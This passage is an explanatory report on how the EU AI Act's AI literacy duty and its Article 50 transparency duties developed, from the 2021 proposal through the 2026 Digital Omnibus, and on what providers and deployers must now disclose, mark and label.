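# AI literacy and transparency in the EU AI Act: what the European Parliament added

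## What transparency rules did the Commission propose, and what did Parliament change?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and amended in 2026. Article 4 requires organisations to take measures on AI literacy, meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way. Article 50 requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain content that AI has made or altered. The literacy duty originated in the European Parliament. The European Commission proposed three of the transparency duties in 2021, Parliament tried to strengthen them in 2023, and a fourth appeared only in the last months of negotiation.

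The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each adopt a position on it. Both must approve the same text, which they usually negotiate with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission published its AI proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue opened the same day. These dates come from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a title shared by several notes in which the Council's Spanish presidency briefed national ambassadors before each round. Because the Council agreed its position six months before Parliament, a phrase that appears in both Parliament's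 text and the final law may have come from the Council.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. JD Supra, a publisher of legal briefings, listed four levels after negotiators struck their deal on 8 December 2023: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk, with separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The transparency duties belong to the limited-risk level. A scholarly note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links them to the danger of impersonation or deceit. A chatbot, for example, can mislead people about what it is even if it does no other harm.

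Most duties fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The 2021 proposal called deployers "users".

### Article 52 as the Commission wrote it

The Commission put its transparency duties in Article 52, which became Article 50 in the final Act. *New EU AI legislation*, by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, reproduces the short article in full.

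The first paragraph of the Commission's proposed transparency article required providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people would learn they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious from the circumstances. Systems that the law authorised for fighting crime were exempt, except where the public used them to report an offence.

The second paragraph required users of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to these systems. Emotion recognition systems infer feelings from data such as a face or a voice, and biometric categorisation systems sort people into groups by bodily traits. Criminal investigators could use biometric categorisation without telling anyone if the law permitted it.

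The third paragraph required users to disclose that deepfakes were artificial. The Commission defined deepfakes as image, audio or video content that appreciably resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Users were exempt where the law authorised the use for fighting crime, or where the exemption was necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts and sciences.

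The Commission's proposal set no deadline for telling people and no form for the notice. Its deepfake rule did not cover text generators, which mattered little when the proposal was published in April 2021 but more after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The proposal also did not require the company behind an image generator to build a signal into its output, so disclosure of a deepfake depended entirely on whoever used the tool.

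### What Parliament adopted in June 2023

Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote sent the file back to the committee responsible for the talks, leaving Parliament's first reading unfinished. The amendments were published in the EU's Official Journal in January 2024, printed beside the Commission's wording (European Parliament, 2024). Amendments 484 to 488 rewrote the substance of Article 52.

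Parliament's amendment 484 expanded a simple notice requirement. People would have to be told "in a timely, clear and intelligible manner" that they were interacting with AI. Where appropriate and relevant, they would also be told which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system, who was responsible for the decision, and how they could object, go to court or seek an explanation. The extra details may have been limited to relevant cases because they suit a benefits office better than a shop's chatbot.

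Amendment 485 would have required anyone using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to obtain people's consent, not just notify them, before processing their biometric and other personal data. The requirement excluded systems that Parliament wanted to ban, including emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. The amendment gives the wrong numbers for two of the three data protection laws it cites, though a recital cites them correctly.

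In Amendment 486, Parliament extended the deepfake rule to text. It defined disclosure as a label clearly visible to the recipient, and wanted the label to name the person or company that made the content whenever possible. But it also limited the rule to content that shows people, without their consent, appearing to say or do things they did not. Parliament's version would therefore not have required a label on a fabricated photograph of an explosion at a government building with nobody in it, which the Commission's text covered.

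Parliament also narrowed the term in the same way in the Act's general definitions, through amendment 203. The general definition differs slightly from the other version because it covers audio, images and video but not text, and has no condition about consent.

In Amendment 487, Parliament kept the exception to the disclosure duty for freedom of expression and widened the one for uses authorised by law, which would no longer have to concern crime. It also wrote a lighter rule for evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional works, including video games. Their makers would only have to disclose that the work contained generated material, in a way that did not hamper its display, and state the applicable copyrights where relevant.

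Under amendment 488, people would have to receive all these notices by their first interaction with the system or first exposure to the content. The notices would also have to be accessible to vulnerable people, such as children and people with disabilities, and include procedures for intervening or flagging where appropriate.

Parliament also added a transparency rule outside Article 52. Amendment 399 created Article 28b for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different products. Paragraph 4(a) required providers of generative models to comply with Article 52(1), the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI, which does not cover labelling output. In its own summary, however, Parliament described a requirement for systems like ChatGPT to disclose that content was AI-generated and to help distinguish deepfakes from real images. Readers of the summary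 could easily conclude that Parliament had voted to make providers mark output at the source, but the amendment contains no such requirement.

### What reached Article 50

A Council of the EU table dated 1 December 2023 is the clearest evidence of what happened next to the deepfake paragraphs. It sets the three institutions' wordings beside a draft agreement. The comparison below also covers the other provisions.

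| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Council's text, December 2022 | Outcome in Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Details of AI functions, human oversight and redress (484) | Absent | Dropped |
| Prior consent for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (485) | Absent | Dropped; a reference to data protection law remains |
| Deepfakes limited to depictions of people (203, 486) | Absent; kept the Commission's wider definition | Dropped |
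| Coverage of text (486) | Absent | Altered: a separate rule for text on matters of public interest |
| Name of the maker on the label (486) | Absent | Dropped |
| Detailed definition of a visible label (486) | Absent | Dropped; a general duty to disclose remains |
| Lighter duty for creative works (487) | Full exemption for such works | Survived, without the copyright notice |
| Notice by first interaction or exposure (488) | Present | Survived; the Council had it first |
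| Accessibility for vulnerable people (488) | Absent | Survived in shorter form |
| Flagging and intervention procedures (488) | Absent | Dropped |
| Interaction duty for generative models (399) | Absent | Dropped as a separate rule; Article 50(1) covers chatbots anyway |

The Council had already written the deadline in the timing rule when Parliament proposed the same one, and the law uses the Council's phrase "clear and distinguishable". Parliament added the sentence on accessibility, which negotiators cut down from a rule about children and people with disabilities to a reference to "applicable accessibility requirements".

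The Council's text exempted creative works from the duty to disclose deepfakes, subject to safeguards for third parties. Six months later, Parliament described these works with the same four adjectives, probably borrowed from the Council, but replaced the exemption with a reduced duty, which the final law kept. A studio that puts a deepfake in a film must therefore tell its audience, but it can do so without spoiling the scene. The negotiators also removed the general exemption for freedom of expression, making the final law stricter on that point than the text Parliament had voted for.

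Parliament's influence looks strongest on text, which neither the Commission nor the Council had covered. By December the negotiators had moved text from the deepfake rule to a separate one. Under that rule, deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a legal analysis, therefore places text outside the Act's concept of a deepfake. Parliament's rule would have covered an invented interview on any subject but not an AI-written report on a budget. The final rule can cover the budget report, but its editorial exemption can apply to either.

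Parliament had a smaller influence on the definition of a deepfake. The Commission put the definition in Article 52, and the Council left it there. The final law places it among the general definitions, as Parliament's amendment 203 did, but restores the Commission's references to objects, places and events.

The documents explain some of Parliament's losses better than others. In its October note, the presidency recorded that Parliament had also proposed an explicit right to a judicial remedy, which member states thought unnecessary because national law already provided one. The same objection would apply to a notice listing such rights, although the presidency did not say so. Parliament got part of what it wanted on emotion recognition through the list of prohibitions, which bars the practice in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

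The Commission and Parliament texts would both have required that people be informed about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, with a policing exception only for biometric categorisation. In a note of 24 November, the Council of the EU proposed to keep a wider exception that also covered emotion recognition. The final law includes the wider exception, so it guarantees people less transparency on this point than the 2021 proposal did.

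### Who introduced the marking duty?

The fourth duty, in Article 50(2), requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, for example with a hidden watermark or signed metadata, so that software can detect the output as artificial. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) distinguishes this duty from the deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes. Amendments 484 to 488 contain no such marking requirement.

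*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) traces the idea of watermarking AI text to an opinion of the French digital ethics committee and then to the G7's discussions in Japan. The earliest trace of the idea in the trilogue papers is the presidency's note of 17 October 2023, which listed possible compromises on foundation models for the trilogue of 24 October. One of them would oblige providers of generative systems to ensure that their output was detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The presidency cited the effect on the "information ecosystem" and wanted technology-neutral wording because no settled technique yet existed for machine-generated text.

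Six weeks later, the proposal had become a draft article in a compromise that the Council of the EU circulated on 28 November. The draft added the machine-readable format and required technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. It placed the duty on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to a bracketed remark in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, the watermarking provision had since moved to Article 52. As a result, the duty applied to AI systems that generate content, including open-source systems, because the draft's open-source exemptions did not cover the transparency title.

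Circumstantial evidence suggests that the Commission first wrote the duty. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), relaying press reports, describes an oral proposal by the Commission at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October that set basic good practices for all foundation models and heavier obligations for the most significant. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, also attributed a two-tier approach to the Commission. The Commission circulated a written compromise on 19 November, and the draft of 6 December shows its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2".

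This evidence is not conclusive. The press accounts of the oral proposal mention documentation, source verification and testing, but not marking. The presidency said only that its October list came from "technical level" work, and by then officials had held four technical meetings with Parliament since the previous trilogue. Parliament's negotiators may have favoured the marking duty at those meetings. But the duty first appears in the record in a Council paper, four months after Parliament's vote, and most likely came from a Commission draft.

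Parliament approved the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its summary. Votes against had risen since June 2023, while abstentions had fallen by almost half. The vote completed the first reading. The Council of the EU (2024) noted that it should be able to approve Parliament's position as it stood, because it matched what the institutions had already agreed. The Council approved it that May.

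## What is the AI literacy duty, and how did Parliament create and defend it?

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the system's level of risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no general literacy duty. Its Article 4 empowered the Commission to update a list of AI techniques, and Parliament deleted that article. Parliament's committees drafted the literacy duty in 2022, and negotiators put a shortened version into the Act. In 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from organisations altogether.

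### How two committees drafted the duty

When Parliament works on a law, other committees send opinions to the committees in charge, which for the AI Act were Internal Market and Civil Liberties. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022), dated 16 June, already contained a full article on literacy. Its rapporteur, the member who steers a text through a committee, was Marcel Kolaja of Czechia. His introduction covers AI in schools and the media, social scoring and biometric identification, but not literacy, so the idea may have come from a colleague.

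The Culture Committee's amendment 10 was a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles of an EU law. The committee wanted both citizens and operators to gain the critical thinking skills to spot harmful or manipulative uses of AI, and it expected literacy to promote "democratic control" of the technology.

Amendment 36 set out the duty itself in a new Article 4b, with four paragraphs:

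1. The EU and national governments would promote literacy across sectors, including through education and retraining.
2. Providers and users would ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff and others who operated AI for them.
3. The teaching would cover how AI systems work, their risks and benefits, and how severe and how likely any harm was.
4. Literacy would be sufficient if it helped operators to comply with the Act and benefit from trustworthy AI.

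The committee also wanted to add literacy requirements to the rules for high-risk systems. Its amendment 49, for example, would have required users of these systems to have enough literacy to meet their other obligations and to justify any failure to meet them.

Three months later, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) included a nearly identical Article 4b, as amendment 43. Its rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat. The committee moved the emphasis from citizenship to compliance. Amendment 7 kept the reference to democratic control but replaced critical thinking with the skills needed to comply with the Act and enforce it, and amendment 41 defined literacy in the same terms. The committee also added "affected persons", the people on whom others use AI, and asked governments to take their needs into account.

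The text Parliament adopted in plenary in June 2023 closely followed the Legal Affairs version. Amendment 28 contained the recital, and amendment 214 contained the four-paragraph article. Parliament dropped the severity and likelihood of harm from the list of things to teach. It also left the definition of literacy in the recital, where it would have had less legal force than among the Act's formal definitions.

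### What survived the negotiations

Paragraph 2 of Parliament's Article 4b became Article 4 of the 2024 Act almost word for word. The negotiators added "to their best extent", so organisations had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of literacy. They also moved the first part of Parliament's recital into the formal definitions, but left the words about democratic control in a recital.

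The article no longer included the duty on governments. Instead, the Act gave the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, the task of helping the Commission promote AI literacy, and encouraged voluntary codes of conduct on the subject.

The negotiators also removed the paragraphs on what to teach and what counted as sufficient. Parliament's test for sufficiency had been modest, since an organisation with few obligations under the Act would have needed little literacy to comply with them. Without that test, the Act required a "sufficient" level of literacy but did not specify what it had to be sufficient for.

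### What organisations had to do from February 2025

Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before most of the Act. It had no exemption for small firms, and it covered employees and "other persons" who worked with AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors. Each organisation had to consider what these people already knew, the setting in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it.

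In May 2025, the Commission published questions and answers explaining how it interpreted the duty. It said an organisation should give its people a general understanding of AI, then consider whether it was a provider or a deployer, how risky its systems were, and how much its staff already knew. The Commission did not require certificates or tests, and considered an internal record of training sufficient. But it warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Employees who used ChatGPT to write advertisements, for instance, should learn that it can produce false statements.

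The Dutch data protection authority had already offered a more practical four-step method in January 2025. An organisation identifies its AI systems, their risks and the people who work with them. It sets goals for each group, carries out the training and other measures, and evaluates the results. The guidance was not binding, but it gave organisations a way to show that they had thought about the duty.

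Whether a breach of Article 4 can lead to a fine depends on national law. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of specified duties, but not for breaches of Article 4. It also requires national governments to set penalties for infringements of the Act in general, and these can include warnings as well as fines. The Commission expected national authorities to begin supervising Article 4 in August 2026.

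### An example: recruiters with a screening tool

If a company's recruiters use software to rank job applications, the company is a deployer, and its duty under Article 4 covers those recruiters and any agency staff who use the software on its behalf. The software's supplier is a provider and has a separate duty towards its own staff.

Under the Dutch method, the company would start by listing who sees the rankings and what they do with them. A recruiter who rejects the bottom half of the list needs to know what the score measures, which kinds of applicants the software tends to misjudge, and when to disregard the ranking. A manager who sees only the final shortlist needs less detail, but should know that software helped produce it. The company would record the training and repeat it when the software or the staff changed.

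The applicants would receive no training, but the company must consider the people on whom it uses the system, and a mistaken ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The company might therefore need to do more for its recruiters than for colleagues who use a chatbot to tidy up emails.

### The Commission's case for lifting the duty

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed simplifying the AI Act. An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. Organisations would no longer have a general duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Instead, the Commission and national governments would "encourage" them to do so.

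The Commission argued mainly that the duty was an "unspecified obligation" and that a one-size-fits-all rule did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. It also pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would keep their separate training obligations.

The complaint that Article 4 is a one-size-fits-all rule is weak, because organisations already had to adapt their measures to their staff and circumstances. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a five-person firm without a legal department may spend more time working out what "sufficient" means than on training. But some of that vagueness arose because negotiators removed Parliament's paragraphs on content and sufficiency, which the Commission could have proposed to restore.

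There is little published evidence on costs. The Commission received 106 responses from small and medium-sized firms through a dedicated panel, but the consultation covered a wider package that included data and cybersecurity law. It estimated savings of about €297 million to €433 million for the whole AI proposal, which included many changes besides the one on literacy. It carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. Parliament later chose a different option on literacy, so there were alternatives to compare on that amendment at least.

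Small firms' representatives did welcome the package. EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025) quotes the president of SMEunited, a European association of small businesses, praising the decision to delay certain provisions until standards and guidance were ready. That decision is separate from removing the literacy duty.

### The replies

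In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the literacy change and advised lawmakers to keep the duty on providers and deployers. They did not object to a new task for governments, but wanted it to add to the organisations' duty rather than replace it.

Other critics objected to the package as a whole. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, rejected the claim that the changes were merely technical and needed no impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the Commission's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided. Both criticisms weaken the Commission's case for dropping the literacy duty without closer study, though neither shows that the duty was worth its cost.

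The Commission's assurance about high-risk systems also did not cover most everyday uses of AI at work, such as drafting text with a chatbot, because these are not high-risk. Article 4 is the Act's only general training duty for an organisation that uses AI only in these ways, and the Commission's proposal would have left such an organisation with none.

### How Parliament kept the duty binding

The Council favoured a voluntary model like the Commission's, but Parliament did not. On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The vote covered the whole package, including a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, so it does not measure support for the literacy duty alone.

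The European Parliament's full amendments, in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), returned the duty to providers and deployers but softened it. Organisations would take measures to "support the improvement" of literacy, but would not have to guarantee that any individual reached a specific level. Parliament thus dropped the phrase "sufficient level", which its own committees had written in 2022. The Commission had kept that phrase, but only as something for governments to encourage.

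Parliament also tried to recover part of what it had lost in 2023. It wanted the Commission and national governments to support literacy among the general population, and the Commission to issue guidance on how organisations should comply.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) shows that two right-wing groups, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, had tabled amendments, but Parliament adopted only the agreed compromise. The Council approved the compromise on 29 June. The new law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026).

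| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, to their best extent |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and national governments | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |
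| Final law, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual |

The final law follows Parliament on the main question by placing a binding duty on organisations. Parliament got less on the supporting provisions. The new Article 4 omits the duty Parliament proposed to promote literacy among the general population, and the guidance it wanted became a duty on the Commission to publish practical examples on a website. The negotiators also required the Board to adopt recommendations, including common objectives, to help the Commission and governments promote literacy. Neither the Commission's version of the article nor Parliament's included this task.

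Parliament also lost part of the argument about burdens. In March it had deleted the Commission's statement that the duty placed an extra burden on smaller firms, but the negotiators restored the statement in the final recital, without supporting figures. They offered small firms help with compliance rather than an exemption.

### What the new wording changes

The new Article 4, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and others who use AI on their behalf. This duty "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual.

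Under the old wording, which focused on results, an authority could ask whether staff knew enough, and the organisation could answer that it had done its best. The new wording focuses on the measures the organisation takes. An organisation that does nothing is still in breach. One that gives everybody the same short video is arguably in breach too, because the measures must still take account of people's knowledge, the setting and those on whom they use the system. But an authority would find it harder to object to a reasonable programme just because some employees had learned little from it.

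The practical loss may be small, because the words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty and the Commission had never asked organisations to test their staff. The stricter wording also lapsed a few days before national authorities were due to begin supervising it, so nobody found out how much they could have demanded.

Some educators were content with the compromise. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus, a learning platform that offers courses on AI, welcomed lawmakers' decision to keep Article 4 in a "pragmatically recalibrated" form. The platform has an interest in demand for training, but it is right that the duty remains mandatory.

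The company with the screening tool will face stricter rules later, because the Act treats AI systems that select job applicants as high-risk. Deployers of such systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Omnibus postponed that obligation to 2 December 2027. Until then, the softer duty in Article 4 covers the company's recruiters.

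## What must be disclosed, marked and labelled under Article 50?

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must meet the duties on interaction and marking, and deployers must meet the rest. A company that builds an image generator and uses it for its own advertisements has both sets of duties.

The details come mainly from two documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret each duty with examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission said the guidelines would apply only after they were translated and formally adopted. By November it had published the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

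The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out practical measures for marking and labelling. Organisations can choose whether to sign it, but they must comply with Article 50 either way.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The first duty covers systems that exchange information or actions directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and companion robots. It does not cover recommendation systems, spam filters or translation tools. It also does not cover software that drafts replies for customer service staff, if the staff properly review and send the replies themselves.

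People must receive the notice by their first interaction. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions, financial advice and services for children. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, nor is a vague word such as "assistant" or a technical statement that a system uses large language models.

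The Commission applies the duty strictly to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract. An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, although Article 50 mentions only the first. A provider that cannot predict whom its agent will contact must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

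No notice is necessary if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exemption to cases with "almost no doubt". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a public helpdesk chatbot or a lifelike robotic pet does not. Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences.

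### Marking synthetic content

The marking duty covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. The European Commission treats marking and detection as linked tasks, so others must be able to check a watermark.

The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robustness means that detection still works after common alterations or deliberate attacks. Providers may take cost and the state of the art into account, but they cannot call an available technique infeasible just because their own resources are limited.

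The marking requirement does not cover standard editing, changes that do not substantially alter the material or its meaning, or uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Spellchecking and translation therefore need no mark, but a summary or a cloned voice does. The Commission also excludes source code, single words and messages that pass only between machines. Strictly technical material that stays inside a company can also be exempt if the company has safeguards against its release.

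IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, describes how signatories of the code carry out the marking duty:

1. They record in the file's metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They sign the record digitally so that any tampering is evident. IPTC believes that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from, currently fits this description.
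2. They embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their system has produced.
3. They preserve existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user feeds marked content into their system. Their terms must forbid users to strip metadata from AI-generated content.
4. They provide a means of detection, either as a public specification for others to build on or as free software or an online service.
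5. They make their detection tools interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can use a common standard that sends each query to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Until then, a fact-checker may have to try each provider's tool in turn.

The law firm Bristows notes that free-form text and certain closed systems are exempt from the requirement to combine several marking techniques. The text exemption matters because a chatbot's answer loses any file metadata when someone copies it into another document.

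### Notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Deployers of these systems must inform everyone exposed to them, even if the system analyses a recording later. The European Commission's examples are a message before a computer game that reads players' emotions and a sign at each entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. Article 50 does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, though data protection law may.

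The exemption covers systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. It is easier to meet than the other policing exemptions because general rules on police powers can be enough, even if no law explicitly authorises the undisclosed use. Disclosing the use of a prohibited system does not make it lawful.

### Labelling deepfakes

Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act's definition refers to "existing" people and things. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers that word key, because the definition is aimed at content that could create risks of impersonation. The European Commission reads the definition more broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist, such as a realistic human avatar not modelled on a real person. A court could reject this reading, but for now it brings much ordinary synthetic advertising within the rule.

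The content must also falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. An advertisement that makes a product look better than it is can qualify, but a scene of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Deployers must consider everyone who is reasonably likely to see the content, including children and older people, not just an average viewer.

The lighter rule for evidently creative works covers a film with a digital replica of a dead actor, but not a synthetic teleshopping video. If a deepfake is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt.

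People must be able to perceive the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that signatories to the code use an icon or text label that viewers notice immediately. They embed it in the content unless the user interface can display it on top, and they may add an audible notice. The EU has designed a set of icons for these labels. According to the law firm Philip Lee, a deployer can combine the basic icon with words, for example to show that AI generated only the voices in a video.

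### Labelling text on matters of public interest

The duty to label published text applies only to matters of public interest, which the European Commission defines broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments. It covers a weather service's storm warning on social media and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it falls outside the duty because nobody has published it.

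To exempt text under human review and editorial responsibility, the reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. The exemption no longer applies if AI rewrites part of an article after an editor has approved it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

The duty may therefore change little for a newspaper with working editors. It has a much greater effect on websites that publish AI-written articles automatically, since they must either label the articles or pay someone to check them.

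### Who signed the code?

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, 219 had signed the section on labelling, and some had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section but not the labelling section. The image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are on neither list.

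The figure of 103 is not a count of generators that follow the code, because companies that make marking tools or AI models can sign the same section. The signatories of the labelling section are more varied and include Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, the advertising group Dentsu and several local McCann agencies.

The European Commission and the AI Board have assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to show compliance. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories have followed the code, and may take this into account when setting a fine. Organisations that do not sign must justify their own methods, and the Commission suggests that they compare these with the code's measures. The code is therefore likely to influence them too.

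### Dates, fines and enforcement

Generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, as Slaughter and May (2026) reported, while Parliament had sought 2 November 2026. The extra time applied only to marking. An existing chatbot that also made images had to identify itself as AI from August, but its provider could wait until December to mark the images.

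Nobody has to go back and mark or label content from before 2 August. But under the European Commission's guidelines, an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if its publisher releases it in September without human review. A deepfake made in July and released in September apparently does not, since the guidelines refer only to the date a deepfake was created.

The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies, and for EU institutions the maximum is €750,000.

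National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises the provider duties for systems, such as some chatbots, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain.

### An example: a video of a politician

Suppose a political party hires an advertising agency, which uses a commercial AI generator to make a realistic video of a politician giving a speech she never gave. The European Commission lists a very similar video among its examples of deepfakes.

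The generator's provider had to build marking into the system before putting it on the EU market. The provider must mark both the picture and the sound, and make a detection tool available. It does not have to check what the video shows or add a visible label.

The agency decides how to use the generator, so it is the deployer and must label the video. Its employees have no separate duty, and neither does the party if it only commissioned the advertisement and left decisions about AI to the agency. The agency should also take proportionate steps to keep the label visible wherever the video appears, for example through its contracts with broadcasters. If the video is evidently satirical, the agency can use a less intrusive disclosure but cannot omit it.

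A platform that only hosts the video has no duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but it cannot fine them under this article if they don't. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and marking deepfakes prominently is one measure they can choose.

A private person who reposts the video has not used an AI system, so Article 50 does not apply to him even if he crops out the label. He would also be exempt if he made the video himself for purely personal, non-professional reasons and posted it on social media. Regular income from such posts would make the activity professional. Other laws, such as those on data protection and the use of a person's image, may still apply.

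Once the visible label is gone, viewers depend on the provider's hidden mark and on a person or platform choosing to look for it. This is a serious weakness with political deepfakes, which can spread mainly through reposts.

### Does the marking duty fit generative systems?

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transparency as Architecture* that providers cannot comply by simply adding a mark to finished output. Their first example is synthetic data for training AI. If many training images contain the same watermark, a model may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the objects in the images. Their second example is automated fact-checking, where people and AI repeatedly edit the same text until nobody can separate the human contributions from the AI's.

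The paper predates the final guidelines, and part of its argument depends on the reading that providers must add a visible mark as well as a machine-readable one. The European Commission has since rejected that reading and requires only the machine-readable mark, though detection tools must give results that people can understand.

Hidden watermarks in synthetic data could still distort training. A dataset that no human sees may fall outside the marking duty as communication between machines, and one that stays inside a company may qualify for the exemption for technical material. But neither exclusion mentions training data. A company that sells synthetic images to other developers whose staff inspect them would be unwise to rely on either.

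The guidelines deal better with the fact-checking objection. Providers do not have to record a text's full editing history, and text that mixes human and AI writing still counts as synthetic. A provider can therefore mark the whole output without working out who wrote each sentence, although the mark is then less informative to readers. The editing exemption is of little help, as Schmitt and colleagues anticipated, because an explanation of why a claim is false is new content.

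The paper also questions how a system that gives different answers to the same question can be "reliable". In the guidelines, reliability means how accurately the marking and detection solution identifies AI content, so variation in the system's answers is irrelevant.

Fragile watermarks remain a concern. Compression, resizing and cropping can damage a mark, and the guidelines set no maximum error rate. IPTC acknowledges that no current technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once. The Act deals with this by requiring only what is technically feasible. This is fair to providers, but a provider can comply fully and still produce marks that do not survive ordinary use.

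### How much AI alteration calls for a label?

In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) argues that the use of AI should matter only when it materially changes how people understand the content. The paper's borderline cases include beauty filters, automatic captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces. Sekwenz analysed the code's second draft, from March 2026, which left the definitions to the Commission's guidelines.

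The guidelines settle many of these cases. They also show that marking and labelling have different thresholds, as these examples illustrate:

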